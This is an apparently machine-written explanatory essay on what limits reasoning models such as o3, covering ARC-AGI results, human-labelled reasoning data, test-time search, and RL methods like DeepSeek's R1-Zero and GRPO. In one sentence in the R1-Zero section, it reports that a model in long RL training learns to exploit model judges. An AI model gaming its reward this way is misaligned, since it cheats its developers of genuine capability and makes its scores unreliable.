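# Are reasoning models limited by human-written reasoning data or by test-time search?

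## What was the question about o3, and what did each answer predict?

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, a large language model (LLM) that writes out a long stretch of working before it answers. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024, about three months after its first reasoning model, o1. The same day, the ARC Prize Foundation published its own tests of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, its AI benchmark of puzzles made from small coloured grids. A solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies that rule to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy, but OpenAI's GPT models before o1 had failed nearly all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 solved 75.7% of a semi-private set, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation.

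François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize, wrote that report. He called the result a breakthrough but said nobody yet knew how far the approach would scale. After a jump of that size, progress may continue or level off, depending on which resource runs short first. One candidate was reasoning that people had written or labelled. Experts work slowly and charge a lot, so if o3 had learned to reason from their worked solutions, its successors should stall when the supply of those solutions stopped growing. The other candidate was computation for searching through possible solutions while the model answers. Money buys more of that, so progress should continue for as long as someone pays. OpenAI's own researchers said they had trained o3 by trial and error on a larger scale than o1, which fits neither candidate very well.

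### Terms

Developers build a reasoning model in stages. The first stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, most of it written by people. Given a hard question, a base model continues the text plausibly, but the continuation may or may not contain an answer. It often answers better if it first writes a chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate text between question and answer. A complete chain of thought for one problem is called a reasoning trace.

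In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example responses and train the model to be more likely to produce similar ones. A person or another model may have written the examples, but people arguing about o3 often use "SFT" as shorthand for human-written data.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example responses. The model attempts a task, a verifier scores the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the model towards whatever scored well. The verifier can be an answer key for a maths problem or a test suite for a program, both of which are inexpensive to use and leave little room for dispute. A legal memo has no answer key, but another model can grade it, with more room for error. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, o3 and related models usually start as conventional LLMs trained on a huge volume of human data, and then go through an RL stage.

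Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question after training. The model can use it to produce a single long reasoning trace or to do test-time search, which means exploring several lines of reasoning and choosing among them.

Much of the argument turns on what repeated attempts can achieve, and the standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence:

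pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10%, eight attempts give a 57% chance of at least one success and fifty give more than 99%. If p is 0.1%, it takes about 700 attempts to reach a 50% chance, and if p is zero, more attempts don't help.

The formula applies to one problem at a time. A benchmark mixes problems of very different difficulty, so putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong answer, usually one that is too high. One example comes from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. *o3, Oh My* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2024) reproduced figures from Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu for o1-preview, the early release of o1, which solved about 2% of problems at the first attempt and about 6% at least once in eight attempts. If it had had the same 2% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 15% in eight attempts. So its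 successes must have clustered on a few problems, and it must have had almost no chance on most of the others.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, but a user needs to know which attempt that is. This is easy when a verifier can check the answers. Without a verifier, a common substitute is to take the most frequent answer, and then a correct answer that appears in 5% of attempts is chosen only if no wrong answer appears more often.

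### The plateau before o3

Chollet compared o3 with the GPT series on his own benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later, after a very large increase in scale. ARC Prize noted that programs that enumerated possible rules by brute force had reached as much as 50% years earlier. Chollet explained that an LLM stores millions of small "programs" absorbed from human text, fetches the one that a prompt resembles, and runs it. In his view, more data and parameters add to the store but do not enable the model to combine stored programs into something new, which ARC puzzles nearly always require.

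Chollet already held this view before o3. *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling* summarises a podcast discussion in which he said that existing methods had reached a plateau. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with him, added that the plateau looked more plausible the longer the benchmark went unsolved.

The 0-to-5% record is a good measure of what an LLM could do when simply asked for an answer, but it understates what people could do with an LLM by other methods. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the benchmark, lists a system by Ryan Greenblatt that used GPT-4o to write candidate programs and reached 50%, and one by the team MindsAI that reached 55.5% by fine-tuning a model on each puzzle at test time. The scores come from different sets of puzzles, so they do not rank the systems exactly, but a gap between 5% and 50% is hard to explain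 that way. GPT-4o's knowledge was evidently more useful for solving the puzzles than its 5% score suggested.

Mike Bober-Irizar, whom Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that LLMs do much worse on ARC puzzles as the grids get larger, while people do not. o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, solved 80% fewer puzzles when the grids were enlarged without changing the solutions. Part of the old plateau may therefore have come from trouble reading large grids as text. If so, part of o3's leap came from overcoming that trouble. The o3 that ARC Prize tested had also seen 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles during training, so the comparison with GPT-4o was not quite like for like. Chollet's plateau was real, but it was on one unusual test, and LLMs were improving on many others over the same years.

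A separate worry was the supply of text. In late 2024 several commentators held that pretraining, the stage that produces the base model, was yielding smaller gains with each increase in size. *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeats a list of reasons from that June for expecting a smaller jump to the next generation of models. "Running out of good training data" is one of them. Another is that next-word prediction combined with RL from human feedback may have a limit, although the same line includes the caveat that RL with self-play "may totally work".

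Some people disputed that progress had stalled. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, commenting in November 2024 under Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, pointed out that researchers had measured the diminishing returns from the start and used those curves to plan their models, so returns that shrank as predicted were no sign of a wall. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded a few days after o3's announcement, in a passage that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) posted on his blog. Clark granted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He still thought the talk of a wall was wrong, because the techniques behind o3 had added a second quantity to scale, the compute that a model uses after training.

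The two worries concern different kinds of data. Pretraining uses ordinary writing, which exists in vast but finite quantity. Human-annotated CoT data is worked reasoning that people have to write on purpose, and there has never been much of it. The data worry has since shifted further toward material that has to be specially produced. The first bottleneck that Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines is the need for millions of recorded examples of every kind of job. It concludes that data shortages will slow AI progress without stopping it.

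### Chollet's account of o3

OpenAI had published almost nothing about how o3 worked, so Chollet inferred its method from its scores and running costs. On his account, the model treats a chain of thought as a program in plain English, a list of steps for solving the puzzle. At test time it searches over many such programs, abandons those that don't work, backtracks, and settles on one. The base model suggests steps to try, and a second model, the evaluator, presumably judges how promising each line of reasoning looks. He compared this to the tree search in AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which looks ahead along the moves that its neural network rates highly. Such a search would explain how a single small puzzle could use tens of millions of tokens. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, was reminded of a brute-force chess computer.

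Chollet's account so far is optimistic. Search gives o3 what he thought LLMs lacked, a way to combine old pieces for a new task, and more search had raised its score, at least up to the largest budget that ARC Prize tried. He has reservations when he compares o3's search with the kind of program search he had hoped for.

A program in ordinary code can be checked by running it on the example grids to see whether it reproduces them. Another model has to judge a program written in English, and it may misjudge the unfamiliar cases where judgement matters most. Chollet wrote that o3 also could not teach itself to write and evaluate its programs the way AlphaZero learned to play games, and was "reliant on expert-labeled, human-generated CoT data". AlphaZero began with the rules of a game, played against itself, and learned from who won, so it could produce training data as fast as its computers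 could play, without any record of human games.

The human-data hypothesis comes from this sentence, and nothing else in the report supports it. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that o3's training included some ARC puzzles, but had given no further details. Chollet said of o3's workings that "we can only speculate". The claim does fit an older argument of his, made in a talk covered in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*. There he attributed much of LLMs' apparent progress in their weak areas to human annotators who patched one failure after another, an approach he considered brittle and too laborious to scale. That view of earlier models makes it reasonable to guess, though not to conclude, that o3 also depended on many annotators.

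ARC Prize kept this view for a while. Its *Which AI reasoning model is best* says that developers of models that think in one long stream "always" use SFT to train them to emulate human reasoning traces. That "always" is hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's own analysis of the Chinese company DeepSeek's model that had learned to reason without any SFT.

In Chollet's account, o3 searched under the guidance of a model that had learned from expert traces. If that is right, a shortage of either traces or compute could hold back its successors, and outsiders could not tell which was the bottleneck. A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits progress while the other inputs can still grow. Chollet called for open-source replications to find out which it was.

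### Knoop's three ways to improve

Five weeks later, DeepSeek had released something close to a replication, R1, along with a related experimental model, R1-Zero. Knoop wrote about both in ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). He began with his and Chollet's guess at how OpenAI's models worked. In their account, developers generate chains of thought for some field, have human experts and automated systems label the intermediate steps, train the base model on the result, and then run that model repeatedly at test time. From this he drew three ways to make such a system better at unfamiliar problems.

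The first is to add human labels to the training data. Human effort limits this approach and, Knoop thought, also determines which fields improve. His example was o1, which did surprisingly far worse on the professional law section of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than in maths and logic.

Another method is to search over steps, where the model proposes several possible next steps at each point and the system pursues the better ones. The number of possible paths grows quickly. Three options at each of ten steps give 59,049 complete paths, so the method depends on an evaluator that discards bad branches early.

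The last is to sample whole traces, running the model from the start many times and choosing among the finished answers. A thousand samples take a thousand times as much compute as one, and by the pass@k formula, each extra attempt raises the chance of at least one correct answer by less than the attempt before.

Knoop held that efficiency limits both methods that use test-time compute. He described the ARC-AGI-1 scores of o1 and o3 as rising logarithmically with that compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute again. o1 went from 20.5% to 35% as its average use per puzzle grew from about 7,000 tokens to about 22,000. On such a curve, accuracy keeps rising but further gains become very expensive, and cheaper computation or a better-directed search would give higher accuracy for the same budget. The July 2025 paper *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary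 Program Synthesis* adds that gains from search are usually logarithmic and that the underlying model's abilities eventually cap them. A larger budget can't raise that cap, just as it can't help when p is zero.

Knoop's division is clearer than Chollet's account, but its first item, human labels "aka SFT", treats fine-tuning on examples and paying people to write them as the same activity. A laboratory can also fine-tune a model on traces that an earlier model wrote, keeping only those that reached the right answer. Knoop himself argued that reasoning systems with verifiers can create new, high-quality training data, and that customers pay for some of it whenever they give the model a hard question. The two bottlenecks are then no longer separate, because money spent on search also produces traces that relieve the shortage of human-written ones. In December, Mowshowitz had wondered whether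 o3 owed its abilities mainly to data generated by o1. He wrote that this would already be a form of recursive self-improvement, but he did not know whether it had happened.

### The answer that the choice left out

On the day of the announcement, Nat McAleese of OpenAI described the models much more plainly, in a statement Mowshowitz reproduced. McAleese said that o1 was "just" an LLM trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 was the result of scaling up that reinforcement learning. He didn't mention tree search or experts labelling steps.

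This kind of training runs in a loop. The model writes several reasoning traces for a problem, and a verifier checks their final answers. Training then makes the successful traces more probable and the unsuccessful ones less probable, and the slightly better model moves on to the next problem. People still supply the base model's training text, the problems and usually the answer key, but they no longer have to write the reasoning. In that respect, the loop resembles AlphaZero's self-play more than Chollet acknowledged, with the answer key in place of the game rules that determine the winner.

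The loop also needs problems of the right difficulty. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and training allows sixteen, the formula above gives it a less than 2% chance of any success, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. A commenter under *o3*, a LessWrong post from the week of the announcement, expected mathematics and programming to gain most, because a proof checker or a set of unit tests supplies a reliable reward for every trace. For softer subjects the commenter saw two possible routes. A model could act as judge, or the taste for good reasoning that a model picks up in maths might carry over. The commenter was not very hopeful about the second, because o1 did not outclass Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on soft tasks nearly as clearly as it did in maths.

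This gives three answers to the question of what limits models like o3, and they lead to different expectations.

| If the limit is ... | Shape of progress | Domains that improve | What laboratories buy | When human traces are removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-annotated CoT data | Quick gains, then a plateau as expert traces run short | Those where experts have written or labelled traces | Experts' time | Reasoning gets much worse or never appears |
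| Test-time search | Roughly equal gains for each multiplication of compute per question, up to the model's ceiling | Those where an evaluator can pick out good answers | Chips for answering questions | Little changes while the search budget stays the same |
| RL on traces the model writes itself | Gains as RL compute and checkable tasks grow, slower once RL fills the training budget | Maths and code first, others through transfer or model judges | Chips for training, RL environments, verifiers | Reasoning still appears wherever a verifier exists |

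Epoch AI forecast the slowdown in the last row. If RL training compute kept growing tenfold every few months, as it seemed to between o1 and o3, it would catch up with the largest training runs within perhaps a year. After that it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

Several of these predictions overlap, so some of the evidence cited for one answer fits another just as well. Knoop took o1's weak result in law as a sign of missing human data, but law also lacks an easy way to check answers, so the RL answer predicts the same weakness. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to see whether buying a large amount of lawyers' worked reasoning closes the gap. Strong gains in maths fit both search and RL. Steady progress after o3 counts against the human-data answer only if laboratories were not quietly buying more human data during that time.

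Other observations distinguish the answers more clearly. If the improvement in these models comes from search, a newer model limited to the same number of tokens as an older one should do about equally well. Under the RL answer, it should do better. The most direct test of the first answer is to remove the human traces from training. R1-Zero, trained without any, had scored 14% on ARC-AGI-1, against 15.8% for R1, which was trained with them. Knoop concluded that fields with strong verification could do without human labels, but that a model still needed them to reason across many fields. He predicted that a scaled-up successor, a hypothetical "R2-Zero", would beat ARC-AGI-1 without supervised fine-tuning.

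## Can models produce the reasoning examples that people used to write?

Chollet's guess that o3 depended on expert-labelled reasoning had some basis in OpenAI's earlier work. Before its reasoning models, OpenAI had published two large datasets of reasoning that people had written or marked. Researchers soon looked for ways to produce such data without human writers or markers.

### Written solutions and step labels

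Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It contains 8,500 school maths problems written by people, with solutions in ordinary sentences. A bright middle-school pupil could solve any of them in two to eight steps. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on the full solutions, but only 5.2% after training to give the answer straight away.

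This kind of data already looked like a bottleneck. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times more training data to solve 80% of the test. They had about 7,500 training problems, so the estimate implied about 750,000 worked solutions for grade-school arithmetic alone. They admitted the trend was hard to extrapolate.

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) also described a partial substitute for human-written solutions. A model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and each solution was marked right or wrong by its final answer. This produced about 750,000 solutions, matching the paper's estimate of how many examples a model would need, which did not specify who would write them. A verifier trained on these solutions to pick the best of many attempts helped about as much as making the model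 thirty times larger. Two years later, *TinyGSM* (2023) reported 81.5% on GSM8K using models with 1.3 billion parameters. GPT-3.5-turbo had written both the training problems and their solutions, which were short Python programs.

An attempt can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning, so OpenAI also had people check individual steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems. People labelled each step as positive, negative or neutral, and OpenAI used the labels to train a process reward model, a verifier that scores every step instead of only the final answer. OpenAI then used this verifier to choose among many attempts by a model based on GPT-4, and the chosen answers were right on 78.2% of a sample from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

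PRM800K is probably the closest public match to the "expert-labeled" data that Chollet had in mind, but a model wrote all of its solutions and people only marked them. Lightman and colleagues used human labellers because they saw no simple way to automate checking the steps, whereas final answers could be checked automatically against an answer key. To make better use of the labellers' time, they showed them mostly solutions that looked convincing but ended in a wrong answer. In a small simulation, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Because human labels would have cost too much, the simulation used a large reward model to mark solutions for the smaller reward models.

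### The first substitutes

A model can write its own worked solutions if it has questions with known answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, about ten worked examples and had it reason through thousands of questions. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and had the improved model try the questions again, repeating the process. Where the model failed, they showed it the answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained on that reasoning with the hint removed from the question.

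On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J reached 72.5% this way. The same model scored 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, and a GPT-3 model about thirty times its size scored 73.0%. On GSM8K the gain was much smaller, from 5.8% to 10.7%. Cobbe and colleagues had used a GPT-3 model the same size as GPT-J, which scored 5.2% without worked steps and 20.6% with human-written solutions. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that in 2022 a model's own solutions to maths problems improved its score about a third as much as human ones did.

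The loop also had limits that later methods share. It stops improving once the model solves no new questions, because it learns nothing from failed attempts, and the hints only partly fixed this. A very weak model can't start at all. GPT-2, for example, failed to bootstrap itself even on addition. On questions with five options, a fifth of random guesses are right, so some bad reasoning gets past the filter.

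Human explanations had faults too. When Zelikman and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rank explanations of the same answers, they were 74% more likely to prefer those from the trained GPT-J model to human-written ones. The researchers took this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not as evidence that GPT-J reasoned as well as a person. That difficulty matters for any plan to buy human explanations in bulk.

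Step labels took a little longer to automate. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) cut a solution off after a given step, had a model finish it eight times, and compared the final answers with the answer key. If three of the eight are right, the step's estimated value is 3/8. For training, they used a cruder rule that counts a step as good if any continuation reaches the correct answer.

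They marked 160 steps by hand to test the automatic labels, which were right 86% of the time with four continuations per step. The crude rule was less accurate with more continuations, presumably because a model with enough tries sometimes recovers from a bad step and reaches the right answer.

The resulting dataset was four times the size of PRM800K, and a verifier trained on it picked better answers to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. The comparison was not quite fair to PRM800K, because OpenAI's labellers had marked solutions from GPT-4, while the test used weaker open models, which write differently. Wang and colleagues left a full comparison of human and automatic labels to future work. Still, labels are more useful to a developer when they fit the model, and a developer can produce new automatic labels for each model, whereas human labels go out of date with the model that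 wrote the solutions.

OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024. In the launch video (transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube), one of its researchers says the first idea that comes to mind is to have people write out their thought processes and train on those. The researcher says the "aha moment" came when the team saw that a model trained with RL on its own chains of thought "can do even better than having humans write chains of thought for it".

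In the launch text quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, OpenAI likewise credits RL with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes and to change approach when one isn't working. OpenAI gave no figures for the comparison, and neither statement rules out some human traces in o1's training. Still, both come from the people who trained the model and date from three months before Chollet's report.

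### How R1-Zero learned to reason

DeepSeek ran the experiment that OpenAI had only mentioned, and published the details in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero was trained with RL from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first learning from example reasoning traces. Its developers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. They argued that written solutions often leave out the doubt and checking that a learner needs to see.

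For each question, the model is briefly instructed to reason before answering and to put the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. It writes 16 attempts, and a program scores each one by adding two rewards. The accuracy reward depends on whether a maths answer matches the reference answer or whether code passes its tests. The format reward depends on whether the tags are in place. Nobody reads or grades the reasoning. DeepSeek also decided against using another model as the judge, because it found that the model being trained learns to exploit such judges during long runs.

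The rewards then have to determine how the model changes. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If attempt i earns the reward r_i, its advantage A_i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, and the further the advantage is from zero, the larger the change. A cap on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting too far from a recent copy of the model keep training stable.

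Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (If all the attempts have the correct format, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58.

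If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been about +3.87 and the other fifteen would have had about −0.26 each, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the question. STaR had the same problem with questions that the model always failed.

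GRPO assigns a single advantage to a whole attempt, so training reinforces useless reasoning steps in a successful attempt along with the good ones. PRM800K's labellers had rated individual steps, which provided the information GRPO lacks. R1-Zero compensated by generating many attempts, about 5.3 million over 10,400 training steps, with 32 questions in each training step.

DeepSeek tracked the model's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems whose answers are all whole numbers. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. The traces also grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives, although nobody had shown it examples of doing so. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, developing this ability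 depends mainly on hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation for RL, rather than on large-scale human annotation.

R1-Zero's AIME score shows that reasoning models don't need human-written reasoning traces to do well at competition maths, at least when the base model is as strong as DeepSeek's. The score doesn't show how much the model relied on human reasoning in its pretraining text.

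ARC-AGI-1 gives weaker evidence because R1-Zero and R1 both scored far below o3's 75.7%. R1-Zero's 14% was close to R1's 15.8%, even though the test is further from the maths and code that R1-Zero had trained on. This shows that human-styled examples made little difference to accuracy at that level, but not whether they would have mattered at o3's. ARC Prize also found little of the incoherence that others had reported in R1-Zero's traces, though R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle and R1 used about 6,000.

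People still supplied most of the questions and answers. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 88,000 questions: 26,000 in maths, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 software bugs to fix, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems, some of them generated by computer. The list may be incomplete, because R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps covered its data 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 questions.

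Either number is large, but a question with a short answer takes far less work to write than an expert's full reasoning, and exams and contests had already produced many such questions. For about 7,700 contest problems whose official tests were not public, DeepSeek had its older model DeepSeek-V2.5 write candidate tests, then kept those that accepted programs known to be correct and rejected faulty ones. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to grade.

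### What people added to R1

R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, its reasoning was hard to read, and it followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these faults, alternating supervised fine-tuning with RL, and tested the model after each stage. The table gives three of the scores reported in *DeepSeek-R1*. IF-Eval measures how well a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers its answers to those of a reference model.

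| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| R1-Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of restyled traces | 59.0% | 71.7% | 50.1% |
| R1-Dev2 | RL on reasoning tasks | 74.0% | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| R1-Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% | 87.6% |

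The human-styled examples in the recipe are the thousands of traces used to train R1-Dev1, but a model produced most of their content. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each question, and DeepSeek kept those that were readable and had the right answer. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style. A language model then used the rewritten traces as examples to convert many more to that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek chose the style mainly for commercial reasons, because users liked reasoning that sounded like a person thinking aloud. As a result, R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or used no pronoun.

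These examples had a mixed effect. R1-Dev1 followed instructions much better than R1-Zero but scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small size of the set. R1-Dev1 had also started again from the base model and had not yet been through RL. Training on a few thousand cleaned-up traces raised the score from the base model's 15.6% to 59.0%, and RL then closed most of the remaining gap to R1-Zero.

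The later stages relied even more on the model's own work. Of the roughly 800,000 examples behind R1-Dev3, about 600,000 were reasoning traces. To produce them, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 answer each question several times and kept only the correct attempts. When a simple rule couldn't check an answer, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference. The other 200,000 examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks. Some of these came from the data for DeepSeek-V3, and human annotators checked the accuracy of the outputs. The examples averaged more than 5,000 tokens, so the full set had over four billion. Writing that much careful reasoning by hand would have been a huge task for experts.

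The full process raised R1's AIME score less than two points above R1-Zero's, or about half a problem on a 30-problem test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, below R1-Zero's 75.8%. R1 gained much more on Aider-Polyglot, a test of practical code editing, where the score rose from 12.2% to 53.3%. Most of that rise came after DeepSeek added the non-reasoning examples and material from software engineering.

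DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, found that it slightly reduced performance, and kept it because people prefer readable traces. In R1, then, human work went mostly into making the model pleasant and broadly useful, and into tasks, such as writing, that can't be scored reliably by an automatic check. The later RL stages also contributed to those improvements, so we can't tell from the table how much the annotators' work achieved by itself.

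### A thousand traces from another model

Once one model can reason, others can learn from its reasoning traces. Training a model on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and it needs only supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek used its 800,000 examples to fine-tune several smaller models, including a 32-billion-parameter model based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. That model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, according to the comparison in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

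"s1: Simple test-time scaling" tested how little data is needed to train a reasoning model. The researchers gathered 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They chose 1,000 of these, favouring hard questions from many fields, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers made it think longer at test time.

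Training on a random thousand examples gave much worse results than training on the selected thousand, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. By the researchers' own automatic grading, only 53.6% of the selected traces reached the right answer. They deliberately kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn a way of working, including its false starts and checks. A model can evidently learn this even from traces that end in a wrong answer.

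Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, got a similar result with 817 examples and the same Qwen model, reaching 57.1% on AIME. Their examples had a more mixed origin, combining official solutions and solutions by human experts with others by R1, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model and Qwen2.5 itself. They removed solutions with wrong answers and chose the best of the rest based on organisation, clarity and frequent self-checking. They also used models to help choose the questions, keeping only problems that strong reasoning models often failed.

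LIMO is therefore not a clean test of human against model-written reasoning, but some of its side experiments come closer. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 100,000 problems with conventional step-by-step solutions, its AIME score fell from 16.5% to 6.5%. Fine-tuning the original model on 114,000 examples with traces from R1 instead raised its score to 50.2%. The two sets also contain different problems, so the traces may not explain the whole gap. In another experiment, the researchers needed uniformly high-quality solutions and had R1 write all of them, describing its solutions as the best available, whereas in 2021 the best available worked solutions to maths problems had come from people.

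These small datasets weaken the human-data answer in a second way. If a thousand good traces are enough to bring out long, careful reasoning, a laboratory could pay experts to write them by hand, and the supply of experts would hardly be a limit. More traces still help, however. A Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples scored more than 15 points above s1's best result. The method also needs a base model that has already learned a lot of mathematics. An older Qwen model of the same size reached only 10.0% after training on the LIMO examples.

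Distillation also doesn't explain where the teacher's ability came from. The s1 model scored slightly below its teacher, Gemini, which scored 60.0% on AIME. A laboratory trying to surpass the best existing model has no stronger model to copy, so results like these can't explain progress at the frontier, but R1-Zero's can because its reasoning traces didn't come from a teacher.

### Search output as training data

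A laboratory without a stronger teacher model can generate reasoning examples by giving its own model more test-time compute. In a January 2025 comment reposted by Willison (2025), Gwern argued that OpenAI gains from a model like o1 largely by using it to produce training data for its successor, and less by selling access to it. On this view, if o1 reaches the right answer after many dead ends, OpenAI can remove the dead ends and train the next model on the clean version, which makes that model better at choosing where to look.

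Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts. Finding a solution then takes a hundred attempts on average, which is far too many for most customers but may be acceptable for a laboratory that needs the solution only once, as a training example. If training on such solutions raises the success rate to one in ten, the next solution takes ten attempts on average. All later answers of that kind then require less computation, and the next model can use the same computing budget on harder problems.

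Knoop made a similar argument about training data from verified searches in his analysis for ARC Prize. He distinguished this data from ordinary "synthetic" data, which in the industry usually means existing text reworked by a language model, with diminishing returns. A solution that has passed a verifier contains something that may be new. He also thought the companies with the most paying users might pull ahead, because those users would finance data that improved the model, and the better model would attract more users. Knoop expected training on verified solutions eventually to eclipse pretraining on human text. He still thought that developers had not overcome the need for expert-written reasoning in general, even though R1-Zero had done without it in maths and code.

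R1's 600,000 traces are a published example of using a model to produce reasoning data. DeepSeek sampled several whole traces for each problem, which is the simplest form of search, and used the correct ones in the next round of training. It is unknown whether OpenAI built o3 this way. But R1 shows that, for problems with checkable answers, a laboratory can relieve a shortage of reasoning examples by using more computation.

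Models can produce useful reasoning examples only where something can recognise a correct solution, and a final answer is an imperfect sign of good reasoning. Models also can't produce such examples for problems they never solve, however large the compute budget. The new examples cluster on problems that a model already solves occasionally, so a laboratory can't simply order them for its model's weakest subjects, as it could in principle from human experts.

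Open recipes have since combined these methods. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a review of how developers build such models, describes a revised s1 whose traces come from R1 instead of Gemini. Muennighoff and colleagues graded 63.0% of the revised set's traces as correct, a higher share than in the original set. The review also covers EXAONE 4.0, a model from the Korean company LG. Its training mixes ordinary chat with explicit reasoning, and includes an RL stage and long examples of tool use that contain the results of the model's commands.

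Step labelling has moved the same way. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) still describes human labels as having the highest fidelity, and as a common starting point for automatic methods and a standard for judging them. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) traces the shift from human labels to automatic ones and then to verifiers trained with formal tools, which check steps by strict logical rules. It proposes checking each step of a program against a declared specification, so that neither a person nor a model has to judge the step.

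In two other recent projects, people mainly check labels that models helped produce. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) labels steps by running sampled continuations, much as Math-Shepherd did, to train a model that writes tests for finding software bugs. The researchers inspected 450 of the labels by hand and corrected 46, about one in ten. *PRO-Step* (2026) studies models that look up documents while they answer, and uses step labels from QwQ-32B, another open reasoning model from Alibaba. People checked 50 of its traces and agreed with 84% of the step labels.

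The automatic labels in *PRO-Step* were least reliable for steps of pure reasoning. Agreement on these steps was only 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, compared with 0.52 for search steps and 0.82 for steps that gave an answer. The researchers attribute the low score to the labeller having to make a subjective judgement about whether a passage of thinking contributed useful new information. People might well disagree about that too, so replacing the model with human labellers would not necessarily give better labels.

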